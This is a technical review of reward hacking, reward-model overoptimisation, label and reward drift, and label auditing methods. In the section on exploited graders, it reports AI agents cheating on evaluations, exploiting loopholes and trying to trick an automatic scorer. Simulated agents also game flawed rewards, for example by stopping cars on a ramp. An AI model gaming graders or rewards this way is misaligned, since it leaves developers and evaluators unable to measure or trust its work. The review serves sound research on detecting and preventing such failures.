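The constants *α* and *β* differ between the two methods. In the first formula, *α* is the initial rate of improvement and *β* sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that improvement. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the policy is no better than at the start. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000 answers.

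Normally distributed errors alone cannot explain the decline, since the true score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training comparison, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

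Later studies found the same pattern with other methods and models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, though a quadratic curve in *d* fitted them about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

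Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data to the theory. They treat optimisation as a choice among normal draws, as in the example above, and prove that the expected true gain Δ cannot exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the true reward, *K* is the permitted divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise this limit, however far the policy moves from the original.

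Their experiment used a judge with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). The highest true gain closely followed the square root of log *M*. If the two are proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by about 40%, and raising it by another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the gain grows slowly with more data.

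### Sudden changes in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing a video game. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes and compared the flawed reward each agent obtained with the true one. Under five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents obtained a lower true reward, and in four of these cases the drop was sudden.

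In one traffic task, an agent controlled cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged the cars and slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks, trained on the same reward, exploited it by stopping the cars on the ramp. This kept the far more numerous highway cars moving and raised the average speed, but left the people on the ramp stuck.

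In most of the tasks, the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated, even for trained agents, so a developer who checked the correlation on recordings would have seen little cause for alarm. Greater capability was not always harmful. In the video game, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored more points.

Whether the insulin agent hacked its reward depends on what the patient wants. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so treatment cost more even after the savings on hospital visits. Pan and colleagues judge the agent by the goal of a patient who wants the lowest expected cost, but a patient who cares only about risk would see no failure.

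Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. They compared only two sizes. Both models had already learned from human-written answers, whereas Pan's agents had to discover their behaviour through reward. This difference in training may explain the conflicting results, but neither study tested it.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

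Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy in place of the true reward. Let *J*<sub>1</sub>(*π*) be the average total of the true reward under a policy *π*, and *J*<sub>2</sub>(*π*) that of the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies *π* and *π′* for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (2 points). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room either fully or not at all.

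This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with a probability of 60% and cleans nothing else. It earns an average of 0.6 points under both rewards. A second policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with a probability of 50%. It averages 0.5 points under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though the second earns more true reward.

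The theorem generalises this to any task with finitely many states and actions, provided the available policies include a region where every small change to the action probabilities is allowed. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and such a sum rises fastest in one fixed direction. If the directions for the two rewards differ even slightly, some small change to the policy raises one sum and lowers the other.

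Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum does not help, because they include such a region too. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by excluding the unusual case in which the frequencies of the policies' actions all lie on one line.

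Skalse and colleagues' definition counts a proxy as hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward only about behaviour that training would never find. They call the definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore proposed another definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and counts optimising the proxy as hacking if the resulting policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the example with normal errors, the proxy is hackable by the first definition, but choosing the best candidate is not hacking by the second, because its true value is still above average.

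This less strict definition allows some positive results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a reward corrected with feedback is not hackable.

### Exploited graders in 2025 and 2026

In another recording that Tian and colleagues scored, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some beside it, but two of the three reward models kept raising the reward. Developers often check such models by testing whether their scores rise as videos of expert performance progress. A model can pass this check by measuring only progress, and a robot that spills some nuts still makes progress. The study scored existing recordings and did not train a policy against the models, so it shows errors that training could exploit but does not show that training would exploit them.

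Language models already exploit graders. In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The usual result is a 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, cheating here includes breaking the rules of a task or taking advantage of loopholes. The result depends almost entirely on how these attempts count:

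| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

According to R&D World, METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts removes data from some of the most informative tasks. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model if it could have solved some of the tasks without cheating. An automatic grader that missed the cheating would report the highest figure, and using that grader as a reward would reinforce the cheating. The evaluation does not establish what in the model's training caused the cheating.

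METR and Redwood Research found that the OpenAI agents involved in the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face had spent days trying to trick an automatic scorer into accepting cheats (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Better reward models, penalties and early stopping

A more accurate reward model helps. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. But comparisons of ordinary behaviour rarely contain the errors that matter most. In the invented example, a developer who examined 1,000 random candidates would find, on average, one that triggers the fault.

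Collecting comparisons of the policy's current behaviour is probably more useful, because optimisation has moved the policy towards the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into *k* rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise the final true score by *βd* log *k*. They assume, without testing it, that the curve has the same constants in every round. The policy also has to show the bad behaviour before anyone can label it, which is acceptable for text but not for a truck on a public road.

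Another remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy diverges from a trusted one. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like early stopping, because the true score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

Divergence is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose a trusted driving policy runs a red light 0.1% of the time and a new policy does so 1% of the time. This tenfold increase gives a divergence of only 0.014 for that decision, while choosing the best of ten ordinary options gives 1.4. A divergence penalty weak enough to allow useful improvement may therefore do little to discourage running red lights.

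Pan and colleagues tested whether distance from a trusted policy could reveal reward hacking. On the merging task, two detectors based on average distance rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A third, based on the range of distances, reached 71% on that task and 88% in the epidemic simulation, but 57% on another traffic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. These percentages are rough because each test set contained only 10 to 23 policies.

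Early stopping works if someone can tell when the true score has peaked. The reward does not show this, because it keeps rising. For text, people can judge a sample of answers at regular intervals. For a truck, the true score includes very rare events. To show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes no more than once per 100,000 kilometres, a developer needs about 300,000 kilometres without a crash, and would have to repeat this for every version of the policy. The sudden changes in Pan's experiments make checking harder still, because a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

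Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to obtain a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment. For physical systems, that validation has to measure outcomes independently of the reward.

### From text and simulation to machines

| Finding | Where researchers have shown it | Application to physical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Selection favours overrated candidates | Mathematics | Wherever a noisy score decides the choice |
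| Proxies are almost always hackable | Mathematics, for finitely many states and actions | In principle, but without a probability of hacking |
| True score rises, then falls | Text, with a model as judge | Plausible pattern, but the constants do not carry over |
| Sudden drops with capability | Simulation | Untested on real vehicles or patients |
| Reward models overrate failures | Videos of real robots | Direct evidence of scoring errors |
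| Models exploit graders | Software tasks | Depends on what the machine can influence |

Optimisation can exploit physical effects that no designer considered. Skalse and colleagues mention an electronic circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that was supposed to produce an oscillating signal but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The example is old and harmless, but it shows that reward hacking does not require software that understands its grader.

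Search is slower on real machines, so a policy can find fewer behaviours that the reward scores too highly. Attempts take time and equipment, and a failure can cause lasting damage, as the survey *Physical AI* points out. Developers therefore often train in simulation, where an agent can make millions of attempts, but the simulator adds errors of its own.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition of hackability to learned simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy does better than another in simulation but worse in reality, even though the reward is correct in both. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies unless the simulator ranks all policies as reality does. Unlike with rewards, restricting the choice to a finite list of policies does not guarantee safety. The paper also derives a planning horizon within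 which any such reversal in ranking stays below a chosen size. Beyond that horizon, a truck policy trained with a correct reward could still learn to brake late because the simulated tyres grip better than real ones.

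## How labels and rewards drift

Labels and rewards drift when they become wrong without anyone editing them. This can happen because roads, patients or policies change, or because new labels come from different people and machines. Testing on the old data will not reveal drift, because a detector that passed two years ago will still pass the same test today.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Visible without fresh labels? |
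|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A truck trained on summer recordings drives through snow | Usually, by comparing new recordings with old ones |
| Relation between input and right answer | Bacteria that look the same to an instrument become resistant to a drug | No |
| Definition of the right answer | A new guideline counts people sitting on the road as pedestrians | Not from the data, but the guideline shows it |
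| Instrument that produces the label | A new annotation company skips half-hidden people, or a lidar shifts in its mount | Sensor faults often, changes among annotators rarely |

Inputs can change before a model is finished. Schmitt and colleagues list slow data collection as a failure mode because the season may have changed by the time the model is trained. Software can detect snow in the recordings, but testing whether the model works in snow requires labels from snowy roads.

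A change in the relation between input and answer is harder to notice. Some laboratories use models to predict whether an antibiotic will work from a mass spectrometer's measurements of the molecules in a bacterial sample. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* reports that the performance of these models fell within 6 to 12 months. The researchers suspect that the bacteria changed. They think the spectrometer is a less likely cause because laboratories usually calibrate it with a standard sample in each run.

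A new definition of what to label can change thousands of right answers for the same images. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four public image collections, including the driving data set KITTI. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. The original annotators had marked some areas as "don't care" regions, whereas the new labels cover every visible object. The number of boxes missing from the original labels was 57.4% of the original total. This falls to 2.4% if only objects at least 40 pixels high, with at least 80% confidence in their class, are counted. Most of the missing boxes are therefore for small or ambiguous objects, and a developer has to decide whether the detector needs to find them.

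Routine maintenance can change the measuring instrument. Schmitt and colleagues mention that manufacturers update sensor firmware during development. Saeeda and colleagues use the term "annotation drift" for labels that are misplaced because sensors are misaligned or unsynchronised. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* notes that hospitals also change how they measure and record conditions.

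Labels alone often cannot show which of these changes happened. Suppose annotators used to mark 70% of one kind of dark shape as people and now mark 42%. Fewer of the shapes may be people, or 70% may still be people and the annotators may have begun to skip 40% of those people (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42). Retraining on the new labels makes sense in the first case, but in the second it teaches the detector to miss people.

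### The model-assisted labelling loop

When a model proposes labels and later trains on the corrected result, its omissions can accumulate. Suppose a company repeats this in rounds, each with a new batch of images. In round *n*, a share *m<sub>n</sub>* of the objects is missing from the labels. The model trained on them misses the same share, plus a further share *a* of its own. Reviewers then restore a share *r* of everything that is missing:

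$$m_{n+1} = (1-r)(m_n + a)$$

The missing share settles where one round no longer changes it:

$$m^{*} = \frac{(1-r)\,a}{r}$$

With *a* = 3%, the share of missing objects settles at 3% if reviewers restore half of them and at 12% if they restore a fifth. In the second case, a company that starts with complete labels is missing 2.4% of objects after one round and 10.7% after ten. No single round adds more than 2.4 percentage points, so a comparison with the previous batch may not cause alarm.

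This illustration assumes that the model repeats every omission in its training labels, that it trains only on the latest batch, and that *a* and *r* stay the same in every round. The first assumption is too pessimistic for random omissions, which networks tolerate well, but more realistic for kinds of objects that annotators miss repeatedly.

Experiments give some idea of *r*. In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020) asked ten pathology experts to label cells in microscope images from animals, first without help and then, after a two-week break, by correcting proposed labels. The researchers had deleted some correct labels from the proposals without telling the experts. The last column below applies the formula to their results, with *a* = 3%.

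| Cells deleted from the proposals | Restored with proposals (*r*) | Found without proposals | Missing share in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cells in horses with asthma | 78% | 84% | 0.8% |
| Dividing tumour cells, easy to spot | 41% | 66% | 4.3% |
| Dividing tumour cells, medium | 26% | 43% | 8.5% |
| Dividing tumour cells, hard to spot | 18% | 26% | 13.7% |
| Iron-containing lung cells | 10% | 28% | 27% |

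The experts found fewer of the deleted cells in every row when they started from proposals. The exact values do not carry over to labelling street scenes, because that is a different task and the asthma figure rests on only one deleted cell in each of five images. The experts also left in place 71% to 84% of the false dividing cells planted among the proposals, though they had marked only 14% to 26% of them when working without help.

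Proposals still had large benefits. The time per image for dividing cells fell from 338 to 111 seconds, and the labels agreed better with the reference labels, partly because the researchers had made the proposals from those reference labels. Classifiers trained on one expert's assisted labels were also more accurate, at 90% compared with 84%. Marzahl and colleagues suggest that the planted errors may have done little harm because they added as many false dividing cells as they removed real ones. Errors would not balance in this way in a loop that mainly loses objects.

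Other evidence suggests that annotators' trust in proposals depends on the task. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that students labelling German posts about Covid-19 corrected many of a model's suggestions. Penquitt and colleagues compared the class labels people gave with and without a proposed class. Labels were clearly biased towards the proposal in Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, but the bias was weak or absent in KITTI. In both studies, however, people judged items they were shown and did not have to look for missing ones.

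Labelling some images without proposals slows the loop. In the example with *r* = 20%, if annotators label a quarter of each batch from scratch and miss 2% of the objects in those images, the share of objects missing from the labels settles at about 5.8% instead of 12%.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Medical models often learn from patient outcomes, which change when doctors act on the models' predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within the next six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure stays normal, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

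Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 400 of those flagged would develop shock without extra treatment. Another 90 cases occur among the 9,000 patients it does not flag. Once the model is in use, extra treatment prevents half of the cases among flagged patients.

| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Doctors act on the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded shock among flagged patients | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
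| Warnings that look correct | 40% | 20% |
| Recorded cases that the model had flagged | 82% | 69% |
| Unflagged patients without shock | 99% | 99% |

Two of the model's three scores have fallen, even though the model is just as good as before. The third, the share of unflagged patients without shock, stays the same because no warning changed those patients' treatment.

Retraining on these records changes what the model predicts. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) states the difference formally. If *X* is the patient's data, *Y* the outcome and *ρ*<sub>0</sub> the old model's score, the original model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], while its successor estimates

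$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid X,\ \mathrm{do}[\rho_0(X)]\,\right]$$

which is the risk for a patient whose doctors have already seen the old score. In the example, the successor gives the flagged patients a risk of 20%. If the hospital issues warnings above 30%, these patients no longer trigger one, and doctors no longer give the extra treatment. The recorded risk then returns to 40%, and the next retraining brings the warnings back.

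Akhil Vaid and colleagues tried to measure such effects by simulating the use of prediction models on the records of 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston (University of Michigan, *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*). After one retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged), according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). HealthDay reports that the researchers held the share of deaths the model caught at 90%.

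Using one model can also corrupt the labels of another. Vaid and colleagues simulated this with real patient records. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was trained on data from a period when a kidney-injury model was in use. When both models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how doctors respond and how well treatment works.

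Predictions can also make themselves come true. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the patient does not get the machine and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance. Even if the machine improves enough to save these patients, the records will not show it.

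A model can remain accurate even when its use causes harm. In an example from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), a hospital gives a therapy to patients with slow-growing tumours because a model predicts that they will live longer. Patients with fast-growing tumours, who would have benefited, do not receive it and die sooner. After deployment, the model still distinguishes short from long survival well, because it had already predicted shorter survival for the patients who were harmed.

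A driving system can alter its records in the same way. If scenes are labeled hazardous when the car brakes hard, a planner that slows down early will remove that label from the scenes it handles best. Retraining on the new labels could teach it that these scenes need no caution.

### Recovering the outcome without the model

To check such a model, engineers need to know what would have happened without its warnings. They can withhold its scores for a randomly chosen group of patients, a group that *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) calls a hold-out set. Doctors treat these patients as they would if the model did not exist, so the patients' records provide labels the model has not affected. But these patients forgo any benefit from the model, which becomes harder to justify as doctors come to rely on it.

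Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a calculation instead. They estimate how far the model has changed the overall rate of the outcome, and then correct the scores. In the example, the rate of shock fell from 4.9% to 2.9% of all patients, an effect of −0.02, and the model flagged 10% of them. The corrected share of true warnings is

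$$0.20 - \frac{-0.02}{0.10} = 0.40$$

In their simulations, the recorded share of correct warnings was about 65% below its true value when the probability of treatment rose by 0.16. Their corrected estimates followed the true values closely. But the method needs an accurate estimate of how well the treatment works, and nobody can test whether that estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its warnings.

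Adding the treatment as an input does not reliably solve the problem. Doctors treat the sickest patients most often, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk.

### While the outcome is still unknown

Even unaffected labels may arrive late. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. If the hospital evaluates the model on one month's discharges, the last outcomes arrive 30 days after that month ends. A model that became unreliable on 1 March can therefore be in use until the end of April before the hospital has a complete monthly result. For a model that predicts six-month survival, the delay would be about seven months.

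Evaluating a model on incomplete outcomes makes it look worse than it is. Ten days after discharge, the hospital knows which patients have already returned but not which others will. If it counted everyone else as patients who won't return, some of the model's correct warnings would be counted as false alarms.

In the meantime, engineers can watch the inputs and the distribution of the model's scores, but neither shows whether the relation between input and answer has changed. A long delay also gives doctors more time to change the outcome. The antibiotic models are easier to monitor because laboratory results can be available 24 hours later.

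### Reward models and a changing policy

A reward model is trained on an early policy's behaviour and then used to score later policies, which behave differently. Suppose people's true score for a delivery robot driving through a corridor at *v* metres per second is 4*v* − *v*². The score peaks at 2 metres per second and falls to zero at 4, because fast robots frighten people. The early policy drives at 0 to 1 metre per second, and the reward model can only fit a straight line.

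| Speed (m/s) | True score | Line fitted to 0–1 m/s | Line refitted to 3–4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.2 |

The first line is never wrong by more than 0.2 at the early policy's speeds. But it always rises with speed, so training pushes the robot towards speeds where the line is badly wrong. More data from the early policy would not help, because this is already the best straight line for that range. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that when a reward model cannot represent people's true preferences exactly, training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

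Refitting the model on the robot's new, fast driving corrects the error at high speeds but creates another at low speeds, so the next policy would learn to stand still. A straight line fitted to data from both ranges gives every speed the same score, so the developers need a more flexible model as well as the combined data.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) reports a milder form of this problem in a method for training language models. The reward model became slightly worse when it was refitted only on comparisons between the newest policy and its predecessor. The paper suggests that older data help the reward model retain what it had learned. Repeated refitting also gives the policy influence over the reward model that scores it, because the current policy generates the examples on which the next reward model trains, as *Explaining and Preventing Alignment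 Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes.

Many training programs store past experience and reuse it. After the refit, a stored step at 4 metres per second still carries the old reward of 12.2, although the current model would give it 0.2. The policy would learn from two conflicting rewards. *PEBBLE* (2021) therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, and reports that this stabilised learning and greatly improved performance on simulated robots. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same for traffic control.

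*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested the effect of skipping relabelling. Its method starts with low-quality recordings that the researchers give a reward of zero. A simulated walking robot performed worse when they left those zeros in place instead of updating them. Relabelling makes the stored rewards consistent with the latest reward model, but it cannot correct a fault in that model.

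Engineers can also use stored steps to measure drift. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) measured how much the predicted reward for the same step varied across updates. Large variation means that the policy is being trained on a reward that keeps changing. Comparisons don't determine a reward model's average score, so engineers should subtract that average before measuring variation in a model fitted to comparisons. Small variation doesn't prove that the rewards are accurate, since a reward model can be consistently wrong.

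### What should trigger a review

Some changes are known in advance, so developers do not have to wait for a monitoring system to find them.

| Event | What may have changed | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| New sensor or firmware | Inputs and the position of labels | Compare old and new recordings of the same scene |
| New annotation supplier or labelling model | The instrument | Have the old and new source label the same images |
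| New guideline version | The definition | Find existing labels that contradict the new rule |
| New operating area | Inputs, and possibly their relation to the answer | Label a sample from the new area |
| New policy version | The behaviour to be judged and the outcomes recorded | Have people judge the new behaviour independently |

Adding a new measurement to a model can require a long transition. *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* added urine output to a model that predicts kidney injury. The new version needed about 21% of the data set to perform as well as the old one, so a hospital would have to keep running the old model until it had collected that much data.

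Developers can act on such an event only if they know which labels it affects. A useful record for each label lists the sensor and its calibration, the guideline version, the annotation supplier, any model that proposed the label, and the date. One researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that older data sets become outdated or inconsistent without such information. For medical outcomes, the record should also show whether a prediction reached the doctor. Vaid and colleagues recommend that health systems track the patients affected by predictions.

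*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends storing the scoring rules, prompts, thresholds and scaling with each version of the reward model. Changing a threshold changes the reward even if the reward model stays the same. The survey also advises engineers to look for behaviour that earns an unusually high reward when little independent evidence supports it.

A company can check its annotators for drift by periodically relabelling a fixed sample, much as a spectrometer is checked against a standard sample. Every few months, it gives the same images to its current annotators, hides the earlier labels and compares the results. A difference beyond the annotators' usual disagreement points to a change in the label definitions or in how annotators apply them. Having some annotators use the old guideline helps to separate the two. The sample must stay out of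 training. Because it doesn't include new kinds of traffic, the company also needs labels for recent recordings.

When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the share of missing objects fell from 11.1% to 3.8%. In KITTI it fell from 41.5% to 11.6%, though part of that drop comes from a wider definition of what to label. Three annotators worked in turn, each looking for objects that the previous ones had missed. The study relabelled each collection only once, so it does not show how often a company should repeat the work.

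*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested the effect of regular retraining. The researchers trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need a hospital bed, then simulated its use over the next six years. They measured the chance that the model ranked a random admitted patient above a random patient who went home. This averaged 87.5% without retraining and 89.3% with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months brought no further benefit, at 89.2%.

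The unrefreshed model's ranking was slightly better than on its original data, where it scored 86.0%, but its average daily error in the predicted number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed the change that mattered for planning its beds.

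## How to check labels and rewards

Engineers check a label or a reward by comparing it with another source, such as a second annotator's answer, an expert's audit, a model's prediction or another instrument's reading. The comparison reveals an error only if the other source does not contain the same error.

### Agreement between annotators

The cheapest check is to give the same items to two annotators and count how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 1,000 image patches as containing a person:

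| | B marks a person | B marks none |
|---|---|---|
| A marks a person | 5 | 15 |
| A marks none | 15 | 965 |

They agree on 97% of the patches, but on only 5 of the 35 where at least one of them saw a person. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if both had marked the same share of patches at random. In the example, *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is 0.0092/0.0392, or 0.23. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

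Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, though people often read it as the percentage of items on which raters agree. Saeeda and colleagues report a kappa of 0.8 between the two researchers who coded their interviews and equate it with 80% agreement. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.8 requires 90% agreement, and for the patches above it would require 99.2%.

Kappa also depends on how common a class is. Suppose each annotator independently marks 90% of the patches that contain a person and 1% of those that don't. If half of the patches contain a person, kappa is 0.80. If only 2% do, kappa is 0.57, although the annotators are just as good. A company that demands the same kappa for every class therefore sets a stricter standard for rare classes.

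Low agreement between annotators is a useful warning of a vague rule or careless work. But agreement is measured without knowing the right answers, so high agreement does not show that the labels are correct. If the guideline defines a pedestrian as someone on foot, two careful annotators will both skip a man sitting on the road, and their kappa can be 1. Practitioners told Saeeda and colleagues that agreement is hard to measure on edge cases, which are subjective and have no definitive right answer. Engineers can look for gaps in a guideline by telling a second group of annotators only what the labels are for ("mark everyone the truck must not hit") and checking where the two groups' labels differ.

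### How many labels to audit

In an audit, an expert relabels a random sample without seeing the existing labels. If a share *p* of all labels is wrong, the chance that *n* sampled labels contain no error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An audit of 3,000 labels that finds no errors shows that the error rate is below about 0.1%. If the audit finds one error, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of labels audited, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 4,700 labels.

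The bound applies only to the population that the engineers sampled. If 5% of the pedestrians in the data are partly hidden, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 150 of them, and finding no errors in those 150 labels shows only that the error rate for partly hidden pedestrians is below 2%. To claim 0.1%, the company has to audit about 3,000 of them, and another 3,000 for every other kind of case that matters for safety. Few companies will pay for the 60,000 labels that twenty kinds would take, so they need to decide where a weaker bound is acceptable, such as 1%, which takes only 300 labels per kind.

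The labels also have to be independent of one another. Boxes around one person in 3,000 successive frames provide little more evidence than a single box. Auditors have to recognise errors too. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. A company can measure the share they notice by planting known errors in the sample, as in the earlier pathology experiment.

Auditors have to search whole images to find missing boxes, because a sample of existing boxes cannot contain a missing one. Penquitt and colleagues drew 600 images at random from each of three collections and used all 500 validation images of Cityscapes. Three experts divided up the images and looked for every visible object. The resulting figure of 41.5% for KITTI's missing objects has a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. Because only one expert examined each image, this margin reflects the sample size but not the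 objects the experts overlooked.

Their audit of class labels was too small to show whether relabelling KITTI made the classes more or less accurate. They found wrong classes for 3.4% of the original boxes (± 2.3 percentage points) and 3.5% of the new ones (± 2.4).

### Estimating what both annotators missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, gives an estimate of the objects that nobody labelled. Suppose annotator A finds 900 people in a set of images, B independently finds 880, and 850 people appear in both lists. B has found 850/900, or 94%, of the people on A's list. If B found the same share of everyone, the total is

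$$N \approx \frac{900 \times 880}{850} \approx 932$$

Together the two annotators found 900 + 880 − 850 = 930 people, so both missed about 2.

This works if B is no more likely to find a person A found than one A missed. Street scenes violate that condition because some people are harder for everyone to see. Suppose the images show 1,000 people. Both annotators find all 800 who are in plain view, and each independently finds half of the 200 who are partly hidden. Each list then has 900 names, with 850 in common, almost the same counts as before. The formula gives a total of 953, which implies that both annotators missed about 3 people, when they actually missed 50.

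Engineers can correct this by doing the calculation separately for each group. For the partly hidden people, 100 × 100/50 gives the correct total of 200. They should remove false boxes first, because a reflection that only one annotator boxed would otherwise count as a person the other one missed.

Grouping does not help when both annotators miss the same kind of person. If the images show another 60 people sitting on the road and the guideline leads both annotators to skip them, the counts and the total for all groups stay the same. For the sitting people alone, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

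### Searching for wrong labels with a model

Most labels in a random audit are correct, so experts spend most of their time confirming them. A trained model can instead select suspicious labels for review. A well-known method comes from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*. It has five steps:

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a model on three parts and let it predict the fourth, then rotate, so that no prediction comes from a model that trained on the same example's label.
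2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all examples with that label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. For each example, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable one. If it differs from the label, the label is a suspected error.
4. Count the suspected errors for each pair of classes and scale the counts to the size of the classes. This estimates how often annotators label one class as another.
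5. Remove the suspected errors from training, or send them to reviewers.

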